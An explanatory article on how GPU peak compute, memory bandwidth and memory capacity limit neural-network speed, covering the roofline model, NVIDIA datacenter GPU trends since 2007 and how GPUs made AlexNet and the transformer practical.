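# How GPU compute and memory bandwidth shape AI research

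## How compute and memory bandwidth limit a model's speed

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. AI developers use GPUs, or chips of similar design, to train and run nearly all large neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Most of the work in training or running one is multiplying tables of weights by tables of data.

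Peak compute and memory bandwidth largely determine how fast a GPU runs a model. Peak compute is the theoretical maximum number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) the chip can do per second, written FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that move between the chip's main memory and its arithmetic units. A chip with high peak compute and low memory bandwidth spends much of its time waiting for data. Researchers have changed the design of models, the number formats they train in and the algorithms that run them to shorten that wait.

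### From memory to the arithmetic units and back

*KernelSight-LM* (Yao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU as an array of small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, that share a cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) and a much larger main memory outside the chip. In datacenter GPUs, the main memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack beside the processor. Each multiprocessor contains general-purpose units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, and tensor cores, which only multiply matrices. In one instruction, a tensor core multiplies two small tiles of numbers as matrices and adds the result to a third tile. According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), the tensor cores in one multiprocessor of NVIDIA's H100 perform 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, while its CUDA cores perform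 256 on 32-bit numbers.

To compute one layer of a network, the GPU copies a tile of weights and a tile of inputs from HBM into the shared cache and then into a multiprocessor's own memory. The tensor cores multiply the tiles and accumulate the products, and the GPU writes the finished outputs back to HBM for the next layer. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) points out that a transfer from HBM is orders of magnitude slower than a transfer within the chip. An algorithm therefore runs much faster if it uses each fetched number many times before discarding it.

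A GPU's peak compute depends on the number format. For the A100, a datacenter GPU from 2020, NVIDIA (2021) lists 19.5 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOPs per second) for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores. The data sheet also gives 624 TFLOP/s "with sparsity", which applies only if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so that the chip can skip them. The relevant peak for an ordinary model in 16-bit numbers is therefore 312 TFLOP/s.

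### The roofline model

A GPU task's arithmetic takes at least its FLOPs ÷ the GPU's peak compute, and its data movement takes at least the bytes it needs from memory ÷ memory bandwidth. The two usually overlap, because the GPU can fetch the next data while it multiplies the current data. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online book *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, therefore uses the longer of the two times as its estimate. With no overlap, the task would take the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the estimate.

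Dividing the task's FLOPs by that longer time gives the speed the task can reach:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak compute, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs a task performs per byte it fetches from memory. It is a property of the task, whereas peak compute and memory bandwidth are properties of the chip.

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008) proposed this formula in *Roofline* for the multicore processors of the time and named it after the shape of its graph, which plots attainable FLOP/s against arithmetic intensity. The limit rises in a straight line and then turns flat, like a roof. The corner, called the ridge point, is at the arithmetic intensity equal to peak compute divided by memory bandwidth. Below the ridge point a task is memory-bound, so more bandwidth would speed it up but more peak compute would not. Above it the task is compute-bound,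 and the reverse is true.

(Williams and his co-authors wrote "operational intensity", because "arithmetic intensity" then referred to traffic between the processor and its cache. Later usage has mostly dropped the distinction. The 2026 slides of ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course run by Argonne National Laboratory, define arithmetic intensity by bytes moved to and from main memory, which is also the sense that matters for GPUs.)

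The Berkeley paper gives an early example of a faster chip that helps only some programs. AMD's four-core Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak compute of the two-core X2 but used the same memory channels, so the ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOPs per byte. The new chip did not raise the maximum speed of programs with an intensity below 1. GPU makers have also raised peak compute faster than bandwidth, so GPU ridge points have risen too.

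### A worked example on the A100

The 80 GB version of the A100 moves 2,039 GB/s, or about 2 TB/s. Its ridge point in 16-bit arithmetic is therefore 312 ÷ 2 = 156 FLOPs per byte. (The 40 GB version has the same peak compute but only 1,555 GB/s, which puts its ridge point near 200.)

A layer whose weights form a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix occupies 200 MB at two bytes per weight. When the GPU multiplies this matrix by a single input vector, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 200 million FLOPs for 200 million bytes, an arithmetic intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. The memory can deliver 2 TB/s, so the GPU can reach at most 2 TFLOP/s, or 0.6% of its peak. It spends about 100 microseconds fetching weights for arithmetic that would take 0.64 microseconds at peak speed.

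Now suppose 512 input vectors arrive together as a matrix. The GPU fetches the weights once and uses each one 512 times. The FLOPs grow 512-fold, while the bytes moved grow by only a tenth because of the extra inputs and outputs. The intensity rises to 464, so the task is compute-bound.

| Input vectors at once | FLOPs | Bytes moved | FLOPs per byte | Time for data | Time for arithmetic | Ceiling, share of peak |
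|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 billion | 200 MB | 1 | 100 µs | 0.64 µs | 0.6% |
| 32 | 6.4 billion | 201 MB | 32 | 101 µs | 21 µs | 20% |
| 512 | 102 billion | 220 MB | 464 | 110 µs | 328 µs | 100% |

Multiplying a matrix by one vector takes almost as long as multiplying it by 32 vectors, because fetching the weights takes up nearly all the time in both cases. For B input vectors of length D and outputs of length F, the intensity with 16-bit numbers is BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF). When B is much smaller than D and F, the intensity is roughly B, the number of vectors in the batch. On the A100, the example matrix reaches the ridge point at about 160 vectors.

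The H100 needs a larger batch than the A100 to reach its peak speed. It performs 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and moves 3.35 TB/s, which puts its ridge point near 300 FLOPs per byte. A batch of 200 vectors, which keeps an A100 fully busy, would leave an H100 memory-bound at about 65% of its peak. The H100 would still finish sooner, but its speedup would be smaller than the ratio of the two GPUs' peak speeds.

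These ceilings are higher than the speeds chips reach in practice. The 200 MB matrix does not fit in the A100's on-chip memory, so the chip must process it in tiles and fetch some numbers more than once, which lowers the real intensity. How To Scale Your Model reports that H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their stated peak, even on well-suited work.

### Training, prefill and decode

The rest of this discussion is mainly about language models, nearly all of which are transformers. These networks read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector. The batch size in the example above therefore corresponds to the number of tokens that pass through a layer together, whether they come from one text or many.

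In training, the model reads large amounts of text, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights after each step. Each weight matrix takes part in three matrix products per step, according to Mozaffari. One computes the layer's output, and the other two use the model's error to calculate how the weights should change and what error to pass to the previous layer. Even eight texts of 2,048 tokens put 16,384 vectors through every matrix, a hundred times as many as the A100 needs to reach its ridge point, so training is usually compute-bound.

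Running a trained model has two stages. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass. A prompt of a few thousand tokens reuses each weight a few thousand times, so prefill is usually compute-bound. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU cannot process a single answer's tokens together, and decode is usually memory-bound.

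Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB in 16-bit numbers. An A100 needs 8 milliseconds to read them for each token, so one user's answer can appear at no more than 125 tokens per second, although the arithmetic for each token would take about 0.05 milliseconds.

During decode, the GPU must also read the KV cache from memory for every new token. This cache stores keys and values, two sets of numbers that the model computes for each token and that a transformer's attention step uses to draw on earlier tokens. Storing them saves the GPU from computing them again. For Llama 3 8B, the cache grows by about 131 kB per token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that it takes up 537 MB for a text of 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for one of 128,000, which is more than the weights. At 128,000 tokens, the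 maximum decode speed on the A100 falls from 125 tokens per second to about 60.

Companies that serve models to many users decode many answers together, so that one read of the weights serves the whole batch. With a large enough batch, multiplying by the weights becomes compute-bound. Attention doesn't benefit from batching in this way, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), because each answer has its own cache, which must be read separately. The bytes read therefore grow as fast as the FLOPs, and attention's intensity stays near 1 FLOP per byte in 16-bit numbers, however large the batch.

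### FLOP utilisation and "GPU utilisation"

FLOP utilisation is the share of peak compute that a real run uses. Engineers often call it MFU, for "model FLOPs utilization". *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) defines it as tokens per second times the FLOPs needed per token, divided by peak compute. For each token, training takes roughly six FLOPs per weight, two in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass, plus a term for attention. An 8-billion-weight model thus needs about 48 billion FLOPs per token, and an A100 training it at 2,000 tokens per second would have a FLOP utilisation of 31%.

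NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines the "GPU utilisation" shown in common monitoring tools as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel, a program running on the GPU, was executing. A GPU that multiplied the example matrix by one vector after another without a pause would therefore show 100% utilisation while using 0.6% of its peak compute.

Enskat and Wiesner measured FLOP utilisation and GPU utilisation in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. As the batch grew from one text to 128, average FLOP utilisation rose from about 1% to between 28% and 44%, depending on the GPU. GPU utilisation on the NVIDIA cards was already 40–55% with one text, and on AMD's MI210 it was 100% at every batch size. Enskat and Wiesner attribute the low FLOP utilisation at a batch of one to memory-bound execution. This is probably only part of the explanation, since a single text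 of 512 tokens should put the matrix products above the A100's ridge point. Work that does not shrink with the batch must also contribute, such as the optimiser's update, which reads and rewrites every weight but does very little arithmetic.

Reported FLOP utilisation can be inaccurate or hard to compare. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA reviewed several of the company's internal clusters and found that training runs averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported the figure. For one job on 288 GPUs, the training software reported 54% but the chips' own counters measured 26%, because the software had overcounted the FLOPs the model needed. Studies of inference also use different denominators. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives one share of peak based only on the multiprocessors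 a kernel used and another based on all 132 on the chip. Published figures for decode, which are often very low, are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

A training run at 35% of peak compute can still be compute-bound in the roofline sense, meaning that memory bandwidth does not set its maximum speed. The run may lose the remaining 65% to smaller operations outside the tensor cores, software overheads or waiting for other chips.

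### Links between chips and memory capacity

The third limit is interconnect bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between chips. A model that is too large for one GPU, or too slow on one, runs on several, which must exchange partial results and may have to wait for them. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, carries 600 GB/s on the A100, less than a third of the A100's memory bandwidth. The ordinary PCIe connection carries 64 GB/s.

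The roofline formula also applies to communication between chips, with bytes sent in place of bytes fetched. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, two of Google's TPU chips each take half of a matrix product and then swap partial sums. A bigger batch no longer helps, because the FLOPs and the bytes sent both grow with it, so the intensity (FLOPs per byte sent) depends only on the width of the matrix. With a 45 GB/s link, the chips stay compute-bound only if the matrix is wider than about 8,750 numbers.

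Memory capacity, the number of bytes the chip can hold, determines whether a task can run at all. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 GB, so they cannot fit in the 80 GB of one A100 without compression. Capacity also limits speed by limiting the batch size. With Llama 3 8B loaded, an A100 has 64 GB left for KV caches, enough for about 119 conversations of 4,000 tokens each. Multiplying by the weights reaches the ridge point only at about 160 conversations, so the chip runs out of memory before the batch is large enough to keep its tensor cores busy.

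## How NVIDIA datacenter GPUs have changed since 2007

The ridge point of NVIDIA's fastest datacenter GPU rose from 4.5 FLOPs per byte in 2007 to about 290 in 2025. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), a group at MIT, measured the trends behind that rise in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

### Growth rates from 2007 to 2025

The dataset covers 102 datacenter GPUs, from the C870 (2007) to the B300 (2025). It excludes "superchips", which combine a GPU with a general-purpose processor. Its figures are theoretical peaks taken from NVIDIA's documents, or from online databases where NVIDIA had published nothing.

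For each quantity, they fitted an exponential curve, value = α × e^(βt), where t is the year. The yearly growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. They did this for all 102 GPUs and again for 18 top performers, at most one per year. They chose the top performers by average peak compute across 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, considering only GPUs with a known release price.

Two choices in the 16-bit series affect the result for compute. The series uses 32-bit speeds for GPUs made before 2016, because NVIDIA built no 16-bit hardware until then. From 2017, when NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, the series uses their speed and ignores the slower general-purpose units. The figures below exclude the extra speed from sparsity.

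| Growth per year | Top GPU of each year | All datacenter GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak compute, 16-bit | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Memory capacity | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Release price | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Power | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Compute per unit of bandwidth | 30.2% | 32.5% |
| Compute per dollar | about 37% | 40.8% |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 7.8% |

Compute per unit of bandwidth is the ridge point, so the ridge point of the top GPUs doubled about every 2.6 years. (The 37% for compute per dollar follows from dividing the growth in compute by the growth in price.)

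At the growth rates for all datacenter GPUs, the compute that a dollar buys increases about 31-fold in ten years, while the bandwidth increases about 2-fold. The cost of a memory-bound task such as decode therefore falls much more slowly than the price of a FLOP. However, the price data are weak. NVIDIA seldom publishes prices for its best GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own, so the researchers had to drop about a third of the GPUs from the per-dollar analysis. The prices are also not adjusted for inflation.

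Design power grew more slowly than price, from 171 watts for the C870 to 1,100 watts for the B300. For the top GPUs, 16-bit compute per watt rose by 55.4% a year and bandwidth per watt by 19.4%.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found slower growth. In its sample of 47 AI chips, 32-bit compute doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth about every 4.1 years, so compute per unit of bandwidth grew by roughly 14% a year, half the MIT rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch AI's wider mix of chips and its separate treatment of tensor cores. They count tensor cores together with the other compute units because both compete for space on the same chip. The MIT series is probably more relevant to a buyer who trains neural networks on NVIDIA hardware, but how fast the gap has widened depends on what one counts as compute.

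### The memory wall

In 1995, long before GPUs ran neural networks, William Wulf and Sally McKee argued that processors were heading for a "memory wall". Processor speed and memory speed were both growing exponentially, but at different rates, and "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially." *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) retells the argument with an example. If a processor finds 80% of the data it needs in its cache and fetches the other 20% from main memory at five cycles per fetch, the fetches average one cycle per access. With any slower memory, the processor has to wait, however fast its arithmetic is.

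Gholami and colleagues checked the prediction against about 20 years of server hardware, starting with a 1990s CPU. Peak compute tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, compute grew roughly 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. The yearly growth rates were 73%, 26% and 18%, respectively. The compute and memory bandwidth rates are close to the MIT rates for top GPUs, although the hardware samples differ.

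The same paper plots the memory needed to train well-known networks against the memory of GPUs at the time. Gholami and colleagues observe that researchers designed larger models each time capacity rose. The plot doesn't show which caused which, since demand for larger models also gives NVIDIA a reason to add memory.

### Seven GPUs compared

The growth rates above are averages over nearly two decades, and individual generations differ from them considerably. The table gives dense peak compute (without sparsity) for seven of NVIDIA's main datacenter GPUs and for the B300, an upgraded B200. The P100 figures come from NVIDIA (2016), the V100 figures from NVIDIA (2019), and the A100, H100 and H200 figures from the company's later specifications. NVIDIA's headline 16-bit figure for the H100 and H200, 1,979 TFLOP/s, assumes sparsity, so the table lists half that.

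| GPU | Number format | Dense peak compute (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (FLOPs per byte) | Batch needed (vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 16-bit | 21.2 | 0.73 | 29 | 29 |
| V100 (2017) | 16-bit | 125 | 0.90 | 139 | 139 |
| A100, 40 GB (2020) | 16-bit | 312 | 1.56 | 201 | 201 |
| A100, 80 GB (2020) | 16-bit | 312 | 2.04 | 153 | 153 |
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
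| H200 (2024) | 16-bit | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 206 |
| B200 (2024) | 16-bit | 2,500 | 8.0 | 313 | 313 |
| B200 (2024) | 4-bit | 10,000 | 8.0 | 1,250 | 313 |
| B300 (2025) | 4-bit | 14,000 | 8.0 | 1,750 | 438 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4-bit | 50,000 | 20.5 | 2,440 | 610 |

The last column lets readers compare number formats. In 16-bit arithmetic, the batch needed roughly equals the ridge point. In 4-bit arithmetic, a weight takes half a byte, so each input vector adds about 4 FLOPs per byte and the batch needed is a quarter of the ridge point.

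The B200 and Rubin figures are less certain than the others. NVIDIA advertises the B200 at 20,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Halving that once to remove sparsity and twice more to go from 4-bit to 16-bit arithmetic gives 2,500 TFLOP/s. The MIT dataset, which uses the version sold on eight-GPU server boards, has no GPU above 2,250 TFLOP/s and 7.7 TB/s, and those two values also give a ridge point near 290.

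The Rubin row uses prelaunch figures from *NVIDIA GTC 2025* by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. The figures are not quite consistent. Eight memory stacks, each with 2,048 data lines running at the 6.4 gigabits per second they mention, would deliver 13.1 TB/s, while reaching 20.5 TB/s would require about 10 gigabits per second per line. At the lower bandwidth, Rubin would need a batch of more than 900 vectors.

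The biggest jump in the table is from the P100 to the V100, where compute rose 5.9-fold and bandwidth only 23%. From the V100 to the B200, the 16-bit ridge point rose about 12% a year, or about 6% if the comparison ends at the H200. Both rates are well below the MIT average of 30.2%, so much of the long-run rise came from the arrival of tensor cores. These rates depend heavily on which two chips are compared, but the table shows little sign of a steady 30% annual rise after 2017. In 4-bit arithmetic, the ridge point is rising again with the B300 and Rubin.

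The ridge point has also fallen twice, first with the 80 GB A100 and then with the H200. The H200 kept the H100's 989 TFLOP/s, raised bandwidth by 43% and increased memory capacity from 80 GB to 141 GB. A batch of 200 vectors that reaches about 65% of peak on an H100 can reach 93% on an H200. Decode for a single user could run up to 43% faster on the H200, but a compute-bound training step would run no faster.

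Measurements of scientific software also suggest that bandwidth matters more than peak compute for some programs. Slides from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, compare the V100 with the A100 on nine programs, from molecular dynamics to earthquake simulation. The A100 ran them 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, with an average of about 1.8. Bandwidth rose 1.7-fold between the two GPUs, while 32-bit and 64-bit peak compute on the general-purpose units rose only 1.24-fold. The A100 also had a larger shared cache (41 MB against 6 MB), which must account for some of the gain.

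### Where the extra compute came from

NVIDIA has raised peak compute by packing in more transistors, adding tensor cores and using shorter numbers. Comparing the P100 with the A100 roughly separates the effects of the first two. Peak 16-bit compute rose 14.7-fold between them. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on a chip of about 600 square millimetres, made with a 16-nanometre process, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Beastly Tesla P100 15 Billion Transistor, 16nm FinFET GPU*. The A100, made with a 7-nanometre process, has 54 billion, or 3.5 times as many. Its general-purpose units alone reach 78 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to NVIDIA, which is 3.7 times the P100's figure. Its tensor cores reach 312 TFLOP/s, another factor of four. The extra transistors therefore account for a little under a fourfold increase and the tensor cores for about a fourfold one, but the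 split is not exact because the tensor cores use some of the new transistors.

Tensor cores are efficient because matrix multiplication reuses its inputs. The first version, in the V100, multiplied two 4 by 4 tiles per clock cycle. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions but only 32 input numbers, apart from the running totals, so each input is used in four multiplications. For n by n tiles, the work grows with n³ and the inputs with n², so larger tiles let a chip do more arithmetic for each number it reads from its registers. Patel and colleagues believe that NVIDIA went from 32 by 32 arrays in the H100's generation to 64 by 64 in the B200's. Reusing inputs doesn't make main memory faster, which is why the V100's ridge point jumped.

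Shorter numbers help with the limits on both compute and memory bandwidth. Circuits for 16-bit arithmetic are smaller than those for 32-bit arithmetic, so more of them fit on a chip, and the same memory bandwidth delivers twice as many numbers per second. Epoch AI calculated that 16-bit tensor arithmetic was about 8 times as fast on average as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 15 times as fast on the H100, though part of that speedup comes from tensor cores. Halving the number of bits generally doubles both a tensor core's speed and the rate at which memory delivers numbers, so a B200 needs the same batch size to keep its tensor cores busy in 16-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Training a model in such short numbers requires special care to keep rounding errors from ruining it.

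The machines that print chips can only expose a limited area at a time, and NVIDIA's largest chips are already near that limit. For the B200, NVIDIA joined two chips, or dies, in one package with a fast link between them. Its 2,500 TFLOP/s amounts to 1,250 per die, only 26% more than the H100. The MIT researchers treat the pair as one GPU, which is reasonable for someone buying a GPU but makes it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from better engineering and how much from more silicon.

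In the B300, NVIDIA also replaced many of the units for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI developers do not, with units for 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis estimates that the B300 has over 50% more 4-bit compute than the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 in 64-bit arithmetic, but only 12% faster in 16-bit arithmetic.

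### Where the extra bandwidth came from

Memory bandwidth is the number of data lines between the memory and the processor multiplied by the speed of each line. HBM increased the number of lines. The P100, the first NVIDIA GPU to use it, has a 4,096-bit memory connection, and NVIDIA advertised three times the bandwidth of the previous generation. The company said it made the change because applications spend more time moving data than processing it. Since then, the bandwidth of datacenter GPUs with HBM has grown by 26.8% a year. The bandwidth of GPUs with GDDR, the cheaper memory used in graphics cards, grew at about half that rate over the whole period.

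HBM initially offered less capacity than GDDR. The P100 had 16 GB in 2016, when a GDDR model from the previous generation had 32 GB. HBM also costs more, so its bandwidth advantage over GDDR nearly disappears when measured per dollar. Bandwidth per dollar grew by 4.6% a year for GDDR alone and by 7.8% for GDDR and HBM together.

A larger on-chip memory could reduce the need for bandwidth, as the A100's cache probably did for some scientific programs, but on-chip memory has become hard to enlarge. According to Patel and colleagues, the 3-nanometre process used for Rubin packs arithmetic circuits much more densely than the previous process but barely shrinks on-chip memory cells. Each new process therefore makes it easier to add arithmetic units than cache.

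### Huang's law

NVIDIA reports much faster progress than the MIT study found. "Huang's law", named after chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that the AI performance of NVIDIA's GPUs grows far faster than Moore's law would predict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a 2024 presentation, Huang claimed a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s for the P100 to 20,000 TFLOP/s for the B200, which is 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

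Del Sozzo and colleagues think this is nearly double the true rate. The highest rate they find, with sparsity included, is 73% a year. Their main objection is that the P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers, which carry less information and do not suit every task. Number formats cannot keep shrinking, so the trend cannot be projected forward. The B200's figure also includes sparsity, a feature that "no one uses" according to Patel and colleagues.

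The shorter numbers and sparsity together account for a factor of 8 in the 1,000-fold increase. Without them, growth falls to about 84% a year, which is still above the MIT figure. The remaining difference probably comes from the choice of starting point, because the P100 was the last generation before tensor cores. The B200's 16-bit compute grew by about 53% a year when measured from the V100, which was released a year after the P100.

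The MIT series has a smaller version of the same problem. It counts GPUs from before 2016 at their 32-bit speed, so the switch to 16-bit hardware adds a one-off gain to the trend. The 32-bit speed of the top GPUs grew by about 58% a year, still roughly twice the growth rate of their memory bandwidth.

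## How GPUs made AlexNet and the transformer practical

In 2012, a team at the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition competition with AlexNet, a neural network it had trained on two NVIDIA gaming cards. Its win led most computer vision researchers to adopt neural networks within a year or two. In 2017, a team at Google published the transformer, a network for language tasks. Training it consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, the work GPUs do best.

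### AlexNet on two gaming cards

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.2 million hand-labelled images from the ImageNet collection. Their competition entry, an average of seven networks, left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%, and a single AlexNet's was 18.2%.

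AlexNet has 60 million weights in eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional, so each slides small filters across its input and uses the same weights at every position. The first layer applies 96 filters of 363 weights each at about 3,000 positions, so it uses each weight about 3,000 times per image. The last three layers are fully connected and hold over 90% of the weights. They use each weight only once per image, but the team trained on batches of 128 images, so these layers do about 64 FLOPs per byte of weights in 32-bit numbers. Even the P100 of 2016 had a ridge point of only 29 FLOPs per byte, so AlexNet's training was probably compute-bound.

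AlexNet trained on two GTX 580 GPUs with 3 GB of memory each, taking five to six days for about 90 passes through the training images. The network needs roughly 1.4 billion FLOPs to classify an image and about three times as many to train on one. Each GPU had a peak speed of about 1.6 TFLOP/s. At that speed the run would have taken 1.7 days, so FLOP utilisation was about 30%.

Memory capacity was the other constraint. The weights took only 240 MB, but training also requires storing every layer's outputs for all 128 images until the backward pass uses them, along with a gradient and a momentum value (a running average of past gradients) for each weight. The network did not fit in one card's 3 GB, so the team put half of the filters on each card. To limit traffic between the cards, they let only the third layer and the fully connected layers take input from both. The second, fourth and fifth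 layers use only the outputs on their own card.

The split network trained slightly faster than a one-card network with half as many filters, and its error rate on its five best guesses was 1.2 percentage points lower. This comparison understates the gain because the one-card network kept a full-size final convolutional layer. In every run, the split also led the first-layer filters on one card to respond mostly to colour and those on the other to mostly ignore it.

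Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that AlexNet's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it. They expected to get better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available."

### Models sized to fit one GPU

Many researchers after them also designed networks to fit in the memory of a single card. Gholami and colleagues, whose plot shows larger models appearing each time GPU memory grew, attribute this to the difficulty of setting up and debugging training across several chips without a dedicated team. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a practical guide to machine translation, recommends always choosing the larger of two standard transformers if the reader has an 11 GB GPU and at least a day for training.

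The pattern has never held for the largest companies, and the largest models no longer fit on one GPU. Between 2018 and 2022, according to Gholami and colleagues, the number of weights in the largest transformers grew 410-fold every two years, while the memory of a single GPU doubled every two years. They also describe a way to fit a larger model on one GPU by storing only some of the layers' outputs during the forward pass and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This can cut memory use up to fivefold for about 20% more compute. Researchers who cannot afford a cluster still put much effort into compressing published models until they fit on one machine.

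### Why a GPU can train a transformer in parallel

Before 2017, the best language models were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary of what it has read, called the hidden state, from each token to the next. Each hidden state depends on the one before it, so the GPU must compute them in order. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) point out that this prevents the GPU from processing a text's tokens in parallel. A GPU can still process many texts at once, but long texts take up so much memory that only a few fit.

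The Google team trained the transformer on batches of about 25,000 source tokens, spread over eight P100s. If a recurrent network had read such a batch as 1,000 sentences of 25 tokens, each GPU would have multiplied the network's weights by 125 vectors at a time, compared with about three if the batch had been 25 documents of 1,000 tokens. A P100 needs about 29 vectors to reach its ridge point, so with three it would have run at about a tenth of its peak speed unless the weights fitted in its on-chip memory. A transformer multiplies its weights by the vectors for all 3,125 tokens on each GPU at once, however the batch is divided.

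The transformer replaces the hidden state with attention. The model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens by taking dot products, turns the results into weights that sum to 1 (the softmax function), and averages the values with those weights. For a whole text, the queries, keys and values form matrices Q, K and V, and the calculation becomes

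Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

where d is the length of a key. No token has to wait for the result of another, so the GPU can compute the whole text as a few matrix products. During training the correct text is already known, which lets the model predict every next token at once, with a mask that hides the later tokens from each prediction. This parallelism is available in training and prefill but not in decode.

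For a text of n tokens and vectors of length D, attention takes on the order of n²D operations to compare all pairs of tokens, while a recurrent layer takes on the order of nD². With sentences of 50 tokens and the original transformer's vectors of length 512, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for the recurrent layer. The two counts are equal at 512 tokens, and beyond that attention needs more. The count for attention omits the matrix products that create the queries, keys and values, which also take on the order of nD² operations. On long texts, the transformer's advantage was therefore that the GPU could do its arithmetic in parallel.

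### Training times in 2017 and on an H100

Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer on one machine with eight P100s. They estimated the FLOPs used in training by multiplying the training time, the number of GPUs and 9.5 TFLOP/s, their figure for a P100's sustained speed in 32-bit arithmetic. That is about 90% of the chip's 32-bit peak, and real training runs seldom get close to the peak.

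Counting the operations in the model gives a lower total. Each training step passes about 25,000 source tokens through the encoder half of the model and about 25,000 target tokens through the decoder half, so each weight handles about 25,000 tokens per step. At six FLOPs per weight per token, the base model needs about 10 trillion FLOPs per step, or 10¹⁸ over its 100,000 steps. By this count, the P100s ran at about 27% of their peak for the base model and 37% for the big one.

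| | Base model | Big model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 65 million | 213 million |
| Training time on eight P100s | 12 hours | 3.5 days |
| FLOPs estimated from GPU time | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| FLOPs counted from the model | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| One H100 at 35%, by GPU-time estimate | 2.6 hours | 18.5 hours |
| One H100 at 35%, by model count | 47 minutes | 7.7 hours |

The last two rows assume that one H100 runs at 35% of its 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the bottom of the range NVIDIA's engineers consider healthy. The times based on the model count are more realistic, because the published FLOP figures already include the P100s' idle time, and applying 35% utilisation to them counts idle time twice. A model this small might not reach 35% on an H100, but the base model should still train in an hour or two on one chip, compared with 96 GPU-hours in 2017.

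The team's method of estimating FLOPs also affects their comparison with older systems. They list 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for training Google's recurrent translation system, which scored 24.6 on English-to-German translation by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The base transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of the FLOPs. Because the team estimated FLOPs from GPU time, the recurrent system's total includes any GPU capacity that its sequential steps left idle. The comparison shows how much GPU capacity each model used in training on the hardware of the day, but not how much arithmetic each design needs.

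### The hardware lottery

A design may win a comparison like this partly because it suits the chip. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named this problem. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her oldest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a programmable computer he never built, partly because he could not get components made precisely enough. About a century later, engineers rediscovered several of his ideas, such as conditional branching, when they had electronics that could run them.

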